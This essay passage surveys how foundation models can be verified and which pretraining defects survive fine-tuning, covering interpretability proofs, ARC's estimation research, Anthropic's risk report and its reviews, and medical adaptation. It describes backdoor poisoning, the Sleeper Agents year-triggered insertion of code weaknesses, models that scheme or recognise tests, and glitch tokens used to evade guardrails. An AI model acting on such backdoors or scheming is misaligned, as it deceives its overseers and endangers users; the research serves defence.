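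Shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation. For example, because the model pays little attention to numbers well below the largest, a proof can treat them as a group and assume the worst case for their contribution.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
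| Treat much smaller numbers as a group | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without separating averages from remainders | About 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two rows differ because of an algebraic step. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts that both depend on *y*. When *y* is 1, the first part is 5 and the second lies between −0.1 and 0.1. When *y* is 2, the first part is 1 and the second lies between 3.9 and 4.1. Adding the separate minimums gives 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, although the sum never falls below 4.9. Moving the second part's average for each *y* into the first part makes the first part 5 in both cases and leaves a remainder of at least −0.1, which gives the true minimum of 4.9. This step helps only when the second part depends mainly on *y*, and the researchers use the explanation to find where it does.

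For proofs of the same length, the certified accuracy also tended to be higher in those of the 151 models that fitted the simple account of attention more closely. A proof can therefore test an explanation, because a vague or wrong explanation gives a poor bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this test, which Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and others had used in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024). They studied small networks that had learned to find the single rearrangement of five objects equivalent to two rearrangements in a row. Explanations from earlier papers gave no useful bound. Proofs based on a fuller explanation certified an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every input.

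### Small errors that add up

In the models Gross and colleagues studied, attention scores come from multiplying four tables of weights. One simple pattern accounts for nearly all of the product and is about 620 times as strong as the next, so ignoring the rest hardly changes the scores. But multiplying the tables is slow, so a very short proof has to simplify each one separately and assume that the four discarded parts combine in the most damaging way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof certified almost nothing.

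A simpler case shows why this gets worse as models grow. Suppose 100 parts of a network each add an unexplained error of 0.01, up or down, to the score of the winning answer, which leads by 0.5. If the signs are unrelated, the total error is typically about 0.1 and the answer stays the same. But a proof has to allow for all 100 errors having the same sign. They would then total 1, more than the 0.5 lead, so the proof fails. To fix it, the engineers would need a reason why the errors can't add up this way, and Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short reason exists.

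Nobody seems to have published a compact proof for a deployed language model. Such proofs require complete explanations, which are rare even for toy networks. *AlgZoo* describes a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, released as a challenge to interpretability researchers. The largest network that its makers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 weights. Finding the largest number also has an exact right answer, so "accuracy" has a clear meaning for that task that it lacks for discharge summaries.

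### Estimates that may be revised

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, now aims for something weaker than a proof. Its methods treat parts of a computation as unrelated until someone finds a connection between them.

Suppose the hospital's model prints a fatal dose only when two internal features are active together, and each is active for 1% of notes. All one can prove from this is that both are active for at most 1% of notes. Treating them as unrelated gives an estimate of

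0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or one set of notes in 10,000. If the engineers later discover that both features respond to notes about palliative care, they should raise the estimate, perhaps to nearly 1%. The estimate took no sampling, and it is far more informative than the proof. It could also be badly wrong until somebody notices the connection.

ARC calls such estimates mechanistic. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, concedes that the word has no clear definition, but gives a working rule that an estimate must never rely on the assumption that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. For example, a low error rate on 100 random inputs is not grounds for assuming a low average error rate. The rule applies to individual components as well as to the whole model.

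In *Competing with sampling*, Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) proposed the conjecture behind this work, the matching sampling principle. Under this principle, a mechanistic method can estimate anything that can be estimated by running a network on random inputs, at least as well and with the same amount of computation. The hope is that mechanistic methods will do much better than sampling on rare events. Random tests usually miss these events, and so does training that corrects only the mistakes it samples. In Winer's outline, developers would record structure as training adds it to the model, use this record to estimate the probability of catastrophe, and then train the model to lower that estimate.

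### Results on random networks

So far, ARC has carried out the estimation step mainly for networks that have not been trained. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, start from random weights and calculate the average output over random inputs without running the network on any of them. For a single ReLU, this is a textbook calculation. If its input follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output is

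1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399

Averaging 10,000 random samples would give the same figure with a typical error of about 0.006.

For a whole network, the method updates a description of the activations layer by layer. The simplest version tracks little more than averages. More detailed versions also track how the activations vary together, and then how far their distribution departs from a normal one. In wide layers, each activation is the sum of many small contributions, so a normal distribution is a good first approximation and the corrections are small.

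Wu and colleagues prove that, when the number of layers is fixed and the required accuracy is strict enough, the method needs less computation than sampling, by a factor that grows in proportion to the network's width. In tests on networks 256 neurons wide, its best versions did about 1,000 times better than sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times better with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, June 2026) invited outsiders to improve on the method for eight-layer networks of the same width, with at least $100,000 in prizes for later rounds.

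The results for rare events matter more for safety. The researchers changed the network's last step to output 1 if a number exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise, so the average output was the probability of exceeding the threshold. The method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%, using about as much computation as running 5,695 samples, which would usually include no such event.

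These figures are averages over many random networks, and the theorem also concerns an average. Neither provides the bound for a particular network that a sound verifier would. An engineer who applied the method to a single network could get an estimate that was much too low, with no warning.

Training makes the problem harder because it creates structure that the method assumes is absent. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the work so far to the first step of a proof by induction, with trained networks as the much harder second step. Earlier tests on trained transformers with one to four layers were less encouraging. Jacob Hilton of ARC reported in the talk *Low probability estimation* that methods based on the model's internals beat plain sampling but did worse than methods that search for inputs likely to cause the rare output.

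Wu and colleagues expect that an estimator for a trained network will need a record of how training changed the weights. The maker of a foundation model could keep such a record, but the hospital downloads only the final weights. If the maker did not publish the record, or published a false one, the hospital could not use the method even if ARC's conjecture were correct.

### A refuted conjecture and a restated agenda

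ARC had also hoped to prove something stronger than its principle. When one estimates an average from *N* random samples, the expected squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*. Adding up these errors for every sample size gives

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …

which grows without limit. The stronger conjecture was that some mechanistic method always improves on sampling by just enough to make this sum finite. If so, researchers could have used the finite sum as a formal substitute for the vague word "mechanistic", and set AI systems to search for methods that satisfied it.

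On December 4, 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues announced a counterexample in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, which an internal OpenAI model found and ARC verified in Lean. The counterexample refutes only a version of the conjecture that counts how often a method consults its data. Extending it to computing time may require an assumption from cryptography. Hilton and colleagues consider the main conjecture very likely false.

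The refutation does not affect the matching sampling principle, which requires only that a mechanistic method do as well as sampling. Methods with the finite sum also exist for several problems, such as estimating what fraction of assignments satisfies a random logic puzzle similar to 3-SAT. But the refutation still leaves ARC without a formal definition of its central term, "mechanistic", so it would be hard to settle a dispute over whether a future estimate of a model's risk was mechanistic. Hilton and colleagues regard the person-year they spent on the conjecture as a strategic mistake, because they could have predicted that AI would soon be able to settle such a formal problem.

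Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC in 2026 as its executive director, restated its wider agenda in *Returning to ARC*. The agenda depends on two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has an explanation good enough to predict it. Christiano thinks this very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always explained the surprising patterns they found. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the pattern. Training finds complicated behaviour by adjusting weights step by step, and ARC hopes that a similar search could find the explanations. Christiano gives this second bet less than even odds. He thinks ARC has about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

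The history of mathematics seems weak support for the second bet. People mostly published patterns simple enough to notice, whereas a language model may contain a vast number that nobody would write down. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* objects more specifically that any search for explanations has limited capacity and will use it on whatever helps to predict the model's performance. A model that schemes, behaving well in training while pursuing some other aim, may perform just as well as an honest one. The search would have to explain the scheming without wasting effort on countless other details that also don't affect performance. The same objection applies to the hospital's hypothetical model that describes injuries more mildly after a complaint, if its summaries score as well as any others. Christiano has replied that ARC now has clearer and bolder answers to most such questions, though not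 necessarily more comforting ones.

Other researchers have moved away from such goals. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team described its shift from ambitious reverse engineering to methods it can test on practical problems.

### Explanations that could turn out to be wrong

An explanation that supports neither a proof nor an estimate can still be used to make predictions. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that researchers should use interpretations to judge models only if the interpretations are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. This means an experiment could refute the claim, the finding holds up in repeated runs and on different kinds of input, and researchers can use it to predict where the model will fail. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations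 in Mechanistic Interpretability*, even make falsifiability part of their definition of the field.

The account of the transformers that find the largest number meets these standards well. It implies that the order of the numbers hardly matters, so deleting the part of the attention scores that depends on position should not reduce accuracy. When Gross and colleagues deleted it, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. A large drop would have refuted the account. They found the same mechanism in all 151 models. The account also shows where the models may fail, because the copying step is less reliable for numbers below about 7. This matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about one list in 7,000.

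Researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature connected with refusing harmful requests in chat-formatted text. According to Lee and colleagues, the feature failed to generalise when other researchers gave the same model ordinary web text. The claim was falsifiable, and this result counted against the feature as a general account of refusal. A developer who had used it as an alarm for every kind of input would have been relying on a pattern specific to the chat format.

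Lee and colleagues also describe an imaginary translation model whose training data include no female doctors and no men who aren't doctors. One of its neurons leads it to choose masculine words in Spanish. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would suggest a bias, or to men, which would not. Both readings fit every training example, so this is a case of non-identifiability, but they imply different responses to a sentence about a male nurse. Testing that sentence would show which reading to reject.

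By their assessment, none of four common families of methods now meets all three standards. They rate probes as reproducible but only possibly falsifiable or predictive, and sparse autoencoders as not reproducible. They rate concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts chosen by experts and then base their answer on those concepts, as falsifiable but not predictive. In one study of knee X-rays, performance improved when experts corrected the predicted concepts, as it should if the model uses them. But this check works only for concepts that the experts thought to include.

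The hospital's engineers could apply the same standards to their own findings. If they believed that a feature for complaints caused the milder wording, they could write down how much the wording should change when they turn the feature off, then test that prediction on notes from another ward. A correct prediction would make the explanation more credible, but the engineers still wouldn't know how often the model fails on notes they haven't tried.

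### What developers offer instead

For the most capable models, developers offer a reasoned judgment in place of a guarantee. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers dangers including misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. One of its main claims is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour generally and is unknown to the company. Four supporting claims draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, a review of the training actually used, and tests of the finished models. Each includes the term "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

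Several moderately strong arguments can justify a stronger conclusion, but only if they don't share a weakness. Anthropic itself lists one possible weakness: models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. This could undermine both the tests of the new models and the reassuring experience with earlier ones. As with the two features and the fatal dose, the strength of the conclusion depends on an unproved assumption of independence. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that the overall misalignment rating rose from "very low" in the previous report to "low".

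METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, reviewed the argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were strong enough. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

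The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to block publication, though it made no redactions. Their conclusion is also likely to become outdated. If a model is safe mainly because it can't yet do much harm, the argument for safety weakens as models become more capable, and methods that might miss a higher risk can't be relied on to show when that argument has failed. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on much wider access to the company's data, agreed that catastrophic risk from automated AI research was low. It also found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning of that risk.

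The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also notes that there are no quantified assurances about the safety of general-purpose AI. Cotra (2026) thinks in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and companies don't state their claims in a standard form that outsiders could verify or refute. A good score on an alignment benchmark may show only that training taught the model to do well on the benchmark.

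Outsiders can at least criticise the argument in Anthropic's report. The argument concerns particular models and rests partly on the company's own monitoring of how its staff use them. The maker of an open-weight model does not monitor a hospital's use of it, so even a sound argument of this kind would not automatically cover the hospital's system.

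## Which defects does an adapted model inherit?

The hospital will change the model it downloads, so a defect that the maker missed may not survive in the version that writes the summaries. In 2021, Bommasani and colleagues wrote in their abstract that defects are "inherited by all the adapted models downstream", but elsewhere in the same report they wrote only that AI systems "might inherit" the same biases. Researchers have since found several defects that disappear during adaptation, and even one is enough to refute the stronger claim. They have also found defects that outlast a good deal of further training, so it is more useful to ask which ones survive.

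An adapted model can share a defect with the original without having inherited it. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on its doctors' old summaries, and both the original and the adapted model leave out nurses' remarks. If the doctors' summaries also left them out, the adapted model could have learned the omission during fine-tuning. A proper test is to take two foundation models, only one of which has the defect, adapt both in the same way and compare the results.

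### Why a defect can survive fine-tuning

A model with only two weights is enough to show the mechanism. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and calculates

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose pretraining has set the weights to (1, 5), and the correct weights for the new task are (3, 0). The 5 is then a defect, but x₂ is 0 in every adaptation example.

Fine-tuning tries to reduce the squared error (y − t)², where *t* is the correct answer. The gradient shows how the error changes with each weight:

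gradient = 2(y − t) × (x₁, x₂)

For the example (1, 0), the correct answer is 3 but the model gives 1, so the gradient is (−4, 0). If each training step subtracts a quarter of the gradient, the first weight goes from 1 to 2, then to 2.5 and 2.75, and approaches 3. The second part of the gradient is always 0 because the second input is 0, so the second weight stays at 5 however long the training lasts. The trained model gives the right answer for every input like the adaptation examples, but for (1, 1) it gives 8 instead of 3.

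Each gradient is a multiple of an example, so the total change in the weights is a combination of the examples and lies in their span. Training doesn't change the part of the weights perpendicular to that span, even if no input number is always 0. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are equal in every example. Training then changes both weights by the same amount, and they end at (−0.5, 3.5). Their sum is 3, as the examples require, but their difference is still 4.

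A few relevant examples help, but slowly. Suppose one example in 100 is (0, 1), with a correct answer of 0, and the rest are (1, 0). If each step uses the average gradient over all examples, the second weight falls by 0.5% per step. After 100 steps, the first weight is correct to many decimal places, but the second has fallen only from 5 to about 3.

Many training programs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. This would gradually reduce the 5 even without any examples. In LoRA, however, weight decay normally applies only to the added tables, so it pulls the model back towards the maker's weights.

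### How far this carries over to real networks

Real networks have many layers, and even a second layer changes the result. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) analyses a network in which the first layer calculates features from the input and the second combines them into an answer. It proves that fine-tuning leaves the features unchanged in every direction that the fine-tuning examples don't cover. But the answer can still change, because fine-tuning also alters the second layer.

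The two-weight model can be extended to show this:

y = v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), starting from v = 1, b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 5

Training on the example (1, 0) with a correct answer of 3 changes *v* and b₁ until their product is 3. If the steps are very small, the difference between v² and b₁² stays constant. It starts at 0, so both numbers end at √3, or about 1.73. Training never changes b₂, but the contribution of b₂ to the answer when x₂ is 1 grows from 5 to 5 × 1.73, or about 8.7. If the correct answer had been 0.25, both numbers would have ended at 0.5, and the contribution would have fallen to 2.5. So a defect can grow or shrink even if no adaptation example involves it.

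For deep nonlinear networks there is only an approximation. Yang, Zhang and Bottou (2025), in *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For*, point out that fine-tuned weights usually stay close to the pretrained ones. The new output is then roughly

old output + the sum of (change in each weight × sensitivity of the output to that weight)

This is a linear model again, with the sensitivities in place of x₁ and x₂. Fine-tuning leaves the output for an input unchanged if that input's list of sensitivities is at right angles to the list for every adaptation example. In a large network, the lists are rarely at exactly right angles, because texts on quite different subjects use many of the same weights. Kumar and colleagues found that fine-tuning deep image networks changed the features of unfamiliar inputs, though less than those of familiar ones. The linear model is therefore a reasonable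 guide to which defects are likely to survive, as long as the weights don't move far.

A defect can also be something that pretraining failed to learn. Yang and colleagues give an example with two measurements and four kinds of input. The correct label is "positive" for (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and "negative" for (0, 1) and (0, −1). No straight line separates the positives from the negatives, so the best linear classifier gets the rarest kind wrong and the other three right. It needs only one of the two measurements, and training tends to discard whatever a network doesn't need. If the network has kept only the first measurement, retraining its last layer can't separate (0, 1) from both positives, because the negative input's value of 0 lies between the positives' values of −1 and 1.

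They support this with results from Polina Kirichenko and others, who trained networks on images in which an irrelevant part predicted the label 99% of the time. The researchers then retrained only the last layer on balanced images, in which the irrelevant part did not help predict the label. Accuracy reached 94% on one dataset and 81% on another, compared with 97% and 90% for networks trained on balanced images from the start. Retraining removed most of the defect but could not supply features that the network had never learned well.

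### Wrong labels in the pretraining data

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks* (2023), Chen, Wang and colleagues tested inheritance by deliberately adding errors to the pretraining data. They trained the image network ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, after replacing 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels with wrong ones. For each new task, they froze the network and trained only a new last layer, a method called linear probing.

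On 14 tasks where the test images resembled the adaptation images, networks pretrained with 5% or 10% wrong labels did slightly better than the one pretrained on clean labels, and accuracy fell only when more labels were wrong. When the test images were of a different kind, such as sketches instead of photographs, even the smallest share of wrong labels lowered accuracy. A company that tested its adapted model only on images like those used for adaptation might therefore prefer a foundation model pretrained with some wrong labels.

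A follow-up, *Learning with Noisy Foundation Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), added a vision transformer and compared linear probing with LoRA and full fine-tuning. The effects of the noise, good and bad, shrank as the method changed more of the pretrained network, from linear probing to LoRA to full fine-tuning. After full fine-tuning they were no longer prominent in ResNet-50, but the larger vision transformer still showed a significant gap.

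How much damage an adapted model inherits also depends on its task. When 30% of the training labels were wrong, ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 80.0% to 73.1%. When the researchers adapted the same networks to locate objects in photographs, the score of a standard detector fell only from 38.5 to 37.9. They used 118,000 correctly labelled images for the adaptation, which may explain why so little of the damage remained.

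Chen and colleagues trace the effect to changes in the network's activations. Noise spreads the variation among images over more directions and weakens the strongest direction, which seems to be the most useful for unfamiliar images. To counter this, they pass the frozen network's activations through a small added network trained to strengthen that direction again. For the language model GPT-2, this raised the average score on unfamiliar tasks from 36.7 to 39.1. For an OpenAI model that they could access only through its programming interface, the score rose from 44.1 to 53.5, but an added network without the special training reached 51.3. There are also no versions of these models trained without noise to compare against, so the higher scores don't prove that the remedy removed an inherited defect. *Stabilizing Feature Geometry in Noisy Pretrained Models for Robust Downstream Tasks* disputes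 part of the explanation, because noise also changes which way the important directions point.

In the position paper *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models*, Chen, Raj and colleagues (2024) named this problem catastrophic inheritance and defined it as harm to downstream tasks from flawed pretraining data. One of their examples is CLIP, a model that links images to text. Many visual concepts are rare in its training data, and chatbots and image generators that use CLIP have trouble with those concepts.

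Sun, Han and colleagues (2025), in *From Pretraining to Pathology*, repeated the noise experiment with medical tasks. They pretrained networks on ImageNet with up to 30% wrong labels and applied linear probing to microscope slides of lymph nodes, photographs of skin lesions, and chest X-rays. As the noise increased, the activations became more uniform and carried less of the fine detail that a pathologist needs. They then added two terms to the training objective to push the activations back towards their usual uneven shape, which improved accuracy on data from other sources.

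Their use of linear probing makes inheritance especially likely because it leaves every pretrained weight unchanged. The results also don't support a claim by Hamid Tizhoosh of the Mayo Clinic, whose *Beyond the Failures* (2025) cites research on catastrophic inheritance as showing that even a little label noise can "irreversibly collapse" a network's representations. If the damage were irreversible, the remedy in *From Pretraining to Pathology* could not have worked at all.

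### Which hospital did this slide come from?

Random label errors are artificial, but researchers have also found a natural defect with medical consequences in pathology models, which are trained on huge numbers of images of stained tissue. Laboratories stain and scan tissue differently, so an image carries traces of the laboratory as well as of the disease. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), Edwin de Jong and others tested ten public models and found that all of them strongly represented the medical centre. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a classifier could identify the centre from the activations of nine of the ten with 93% to 99% accuracy. Only one model, Virchow2, represented biological features more strongly than the centre, and only slightly.

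De Jong and others also found that cancer classifiers built on these models tended to confuse an image with images of other cancer types from the same centre, so the classifiers were partly sorting slides by centre.

*Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, suggests that newer models have the same weakness. All 20 models tested had robustness deficits, though some did much better than others. Models pretrained on more data tended to be more robust. Kömen and colleagues also tried to repair the models without retraining them, by making the images' colours more alike and by removing differences between centres from the activations. These corrections reduced the risk of serious diagnostic errors but did not eliminate it.

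Other work is more encouraging. In *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models*, Zhang (2025) trained a small added network to remove information about the hospital while keeping most of the accuracy on disease. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) reports that H0-mini, a small model distilled from a much larger foundation model, was considerably more robust to changes in staining and scanning than other current pathology models.

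Information about the centre becomes a defect only when a classifier relies on it, and the adaptation data influence whether that happens. If 90% of one centre's slides in the adaptation data show cancer and only 10% of another's do, a classifier can get many answers right by recognising the centre. If both centres send the same proportion of cancer slides, knowing the centre doesn't help predict cancer, so the classifier has much less reason to use it, although images from one centre may still look misleadingly alike.

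Tizhoosh reports that pathologists mostly adapt these models by linear probing, because full fine-tuning takes a lot of computation and often lowers accuracy on the few hundred or few thousand slides they have. The usual method in this field is therefore also the one most likely to preserve the original model's defects. He adds that a good score on the final task may hide fragile features in the underlying model. He cites a comparison on more than 100,000 prostate biopsy slides in which a model trained only for that task matched or beat two foundation models once it had enough labelled data.

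### Tokens that the model barely learned

The mechanism of the two-weight model applies almost exactly to one defect of language models. Developers usually build the vocabulary separately from the model, often from different text, so some tokens hardly ever appear in the training data and the model never learns what to do with them. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) calls these under-trained tokens and describes automatic ways to find them in open-weight models. When one appears in a prompt, the model may make things up or produce garbled text, and attackers may use them to get around guardrails. The best-known example was the name of a Reddit user, which had become a single token in GPT-2's vocabulary.

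Each token has its own row in the embedding table, and the model processes an input using only the rows for the tokens in it. If a token never appears in the hospital's notes, fine-tuning never uses its row for input, so the gradient from that use is exactly zero. Some models also use the table to score possible next tokens. Because softmax involves every score, fine-tuning these models changes the row slightly even if the token never appears, but the change only makes the token less likely as an output and doesn't teach the model to process it as an input. With LoRA, developers often leave the whole table frozen.

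Models that share a vocabulary can still have different glitch tokens. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Llama 2 models of different sizes, which use the same vocabulary, had only 1,070 such tokens in common, an overlap of about 34%. The vocabulary creates the risk, but training helps determine which tokens go wrong. Adopters should therefore test the model they use rather than rely on a list made for a related one.

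The maker can prevent much of this. *MUTANT* (2025) compares two vocabularies that share their first 90% of tokens and fill the last 10% with either pieces that span several words or more parts of words. A model trained with the multi-word pieces had far fewer under-trained tokens. The hospital can't easily replace the vocabulary of a finished model, since every row of the embedding table belongs to a particular token. But it could search its records for under-trained tokens, then either split them into smaller pieces before the model reads them or add training examples that contain them.

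### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Researchers can combine each foundation model with each adaptation dataset to separate the model's influence from that of the data. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, did this for cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgment like those psychologists have found in people. They tested 32 biases, including anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate. In one test, the model chooses what share of a budget to allocate, both with and without first being asked whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between the two answers, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1.

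Researchers took two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the set of instructions originally used to fine-tune each one. They trained each model on both sets, three times per set, with different random choices each time. If biases came mainly from the instructions, models trained on the same instructions should have similar bias scores. If they came from pretraining, models built from the same pretrained model should have similar scores.

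Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and measured the distances between the points. The silhouette score compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. It is near 0 when the groups overlap and near 1 when they are clearly separate.

| How the models are grouped | Average distance within a group | Average distance between groups | Silhouette score |
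|---|---|---|---|
| By foundation model | 1.183 | 1.327 | 0.104 |
| By fine-tuning data | 1.235 | 1.282 | 0.028 |
| At random | 1.253 | 1.267 | 0.014 |

Grouping the models by foundation model worked best, and it did about as well as a clustering algorithm that had no information about their origins. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fully fine-tuned, so the result doesn't depend only on the use of LoRA. Still, a silhouette score of 0.104 is low. Models with the same origin were somewhat more alike on average, but their scores varied a good deal, and the random choices in fine-tuning noticeably changed some biases.

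Some biases were barely visible before fine-tuning. On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, the pretrained OLMo scored 0.04 and the pretrained T5 scored −0.03, so a maker who tested only the pretrained model would have found almost none of this bias. After their original fine-tuning, the models scored −0.32 and 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the fine-tuning instructions, most versions of OLMo still had negative scores and most versions of T5 still had positive ones. The pretrained model apparently determined the direction of the bias, even though that model hardly showed the bias.

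The experiment can't show what in the pretraining caused the difference, because OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in training data. Training new models from scratch to separate these factors would have been very expensive. The conclusion that biases come mainly from pretraining is safer if "pretraining" means every difference between foundation models.

### Planted backdoors

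Researchers who plant a defect themselves know what to look for after adaptation. They usually plant a backdoor, because they can turn it on and off with the trigger. The theorem about undetectable backdoors does not establish how easily real language models acquire backdoors or how long they keep them.

An attacker needs few malicious documents to plant a backdoor in a language model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on data that included a small number of such documents. About 250 were enough for every model, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The training data ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, so the share of malicious text needed was about 43 times smaller for the largest dataset than for the smallest. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would have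 to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would be much harder for a large model. Whether a backdoor in a foundation model survives adaptation is a separate question.

The best-known experiment on whether defects survive further training is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and others at Anthropic. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. This backdoor survived the standard safety training of the time, including training on good responses and rewards for harmless behaviour, and it lasted best in the largest models. When they trained the models on prompts that had provoked bad behaviour without the real trigger, some models became better at recognising the exact trigger, which made them seem safer in tests than they were.

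The two-weight model suggests why. If the trigger never appears in the safety training, the training includes no example in which the hidden behaviour is wrong. It can succeed completely on ordinary prompts and leave the response to the trigger largely unchanged.

In later experiments, persistence depended on the kind of backdoor. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Yiming Zhang and others poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data of models with up to 7 billion weights, then trained the models to be helpful and harmless assistants. Three of the four planted behaviours were still measurable. One of them, producing nonsense after a trigger, survived even when only 0.001% of the data was malicious. The fourth, complying with harmful requests, did not measurably persist. Safety training may have corrected it directly, since that training contains many examples of refusing such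 requests.

In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Sara Price and others planted backdoors that became active when the model read headlines about events that happened after its training data ended. Ordinary safety training worked well against these backdoors, though it had worked poorly against simpler triggers such as a fixed phrase. The advantage was smaller in the larger model they tested. One possible reason for the advantage is that "recent news" is a vague category that overlaps with far more ordinary texts than a fixed phrase does.

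Chen, Raj and colleagues cite an earlier study that put the probability of a fine-tuned model inheriting backdoors and similar weaknesses at about 50%. A table in the same position paper gives the figure as "at least 50%". Even that is a much weaker claim than the 2021 one about all adapted models. Results also vary so much between types of backdoor that an average is a poor guide to any particular one.

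Adapted models can also inherit security weaknesses that nobody planted. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that vulnerabilities to adversarial prompts carry over from pretrained language models to their fine-tuned versions.

### Evidence that the adaptation data matter more

The clearest evidence against the 2021 claim comes from work on social bias. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested the bias transfer hypothesis, the theory that stereotypes a model learns in pretraining turn into harmful behaviour after fine-tuning. Their tasks were predicting people's occupations from short biographies and recognising toxic comments. If the hypothesis were right, making the pretrained model less biased should have made the fine-tuned classifier fairer.

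Steed and colleagues found that reducing bias in the pretrained model before fine-tuning made little difference. Disparities in how the classifiers treated groups of people followed the biases in the fine-tuning data more closely than those in the pretrained model. They therefore recommend that developers pay more attention to the fine-tuning data. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) takes the same position.

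Pretraining still mattered in one important case. Steed and colleagues tried to correct the fine-tuning data by changing how often words for certain groups appeared with particular labels, but these simple changes had no effect when the model had been pretrained. The hospital could likewise balance its records and find that the model's behaviour hardly changed.

*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) had earlier found that reducing bias in a pretrained model can make models fine-tuned from it less biased, across hate speech, toxicity, occupations and the interpretation of pronouns. The researchers first trained a language model to be less biased on one or more tasks. They then replaced its last layer and fine-tuned it on another task without any further effort to reduce bias.

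These findings conflict less than they seem to, because "reducing bias in the pretrained model" can mean different things. Changing the associations between words may not affect the features that a classifier later uses, while training the model on a related task with a penalty for biased decisions is more likely to affect them. This explanation fits both results, but testing it would require an experiment that applied both kinds of repair to the same models and tasks.

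A similar explanation applies to why Steed and colleagues found that the fine-tuning data mattered more than the foundation model, while Itzhak and colleagues found the opposite. A dataset of biographies contains thousands of examples that pair men and women with occupations, so it directly teaches the classifier how to treat them. General instructions for a chat assistant seldom bear on anchoring or belief bias, so fine-tuning on them changes the model's style and helpfulness, while its biases depend more on the foundation model.

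### When a defect persists, weakens or disappears

The most consistent experimental finding is that the adaptation examples matter. A defect is likely to persist if those examples never require behavior that conflicts with it. Examples include a backdoor whose trigger is absent from the new data and the mishandling of a token that the new data don't contain. Fine-tuning can also strengthen a defect that the new data share, as when a model that leaves out certain details is trained on old discharge summaries with the same omissions.

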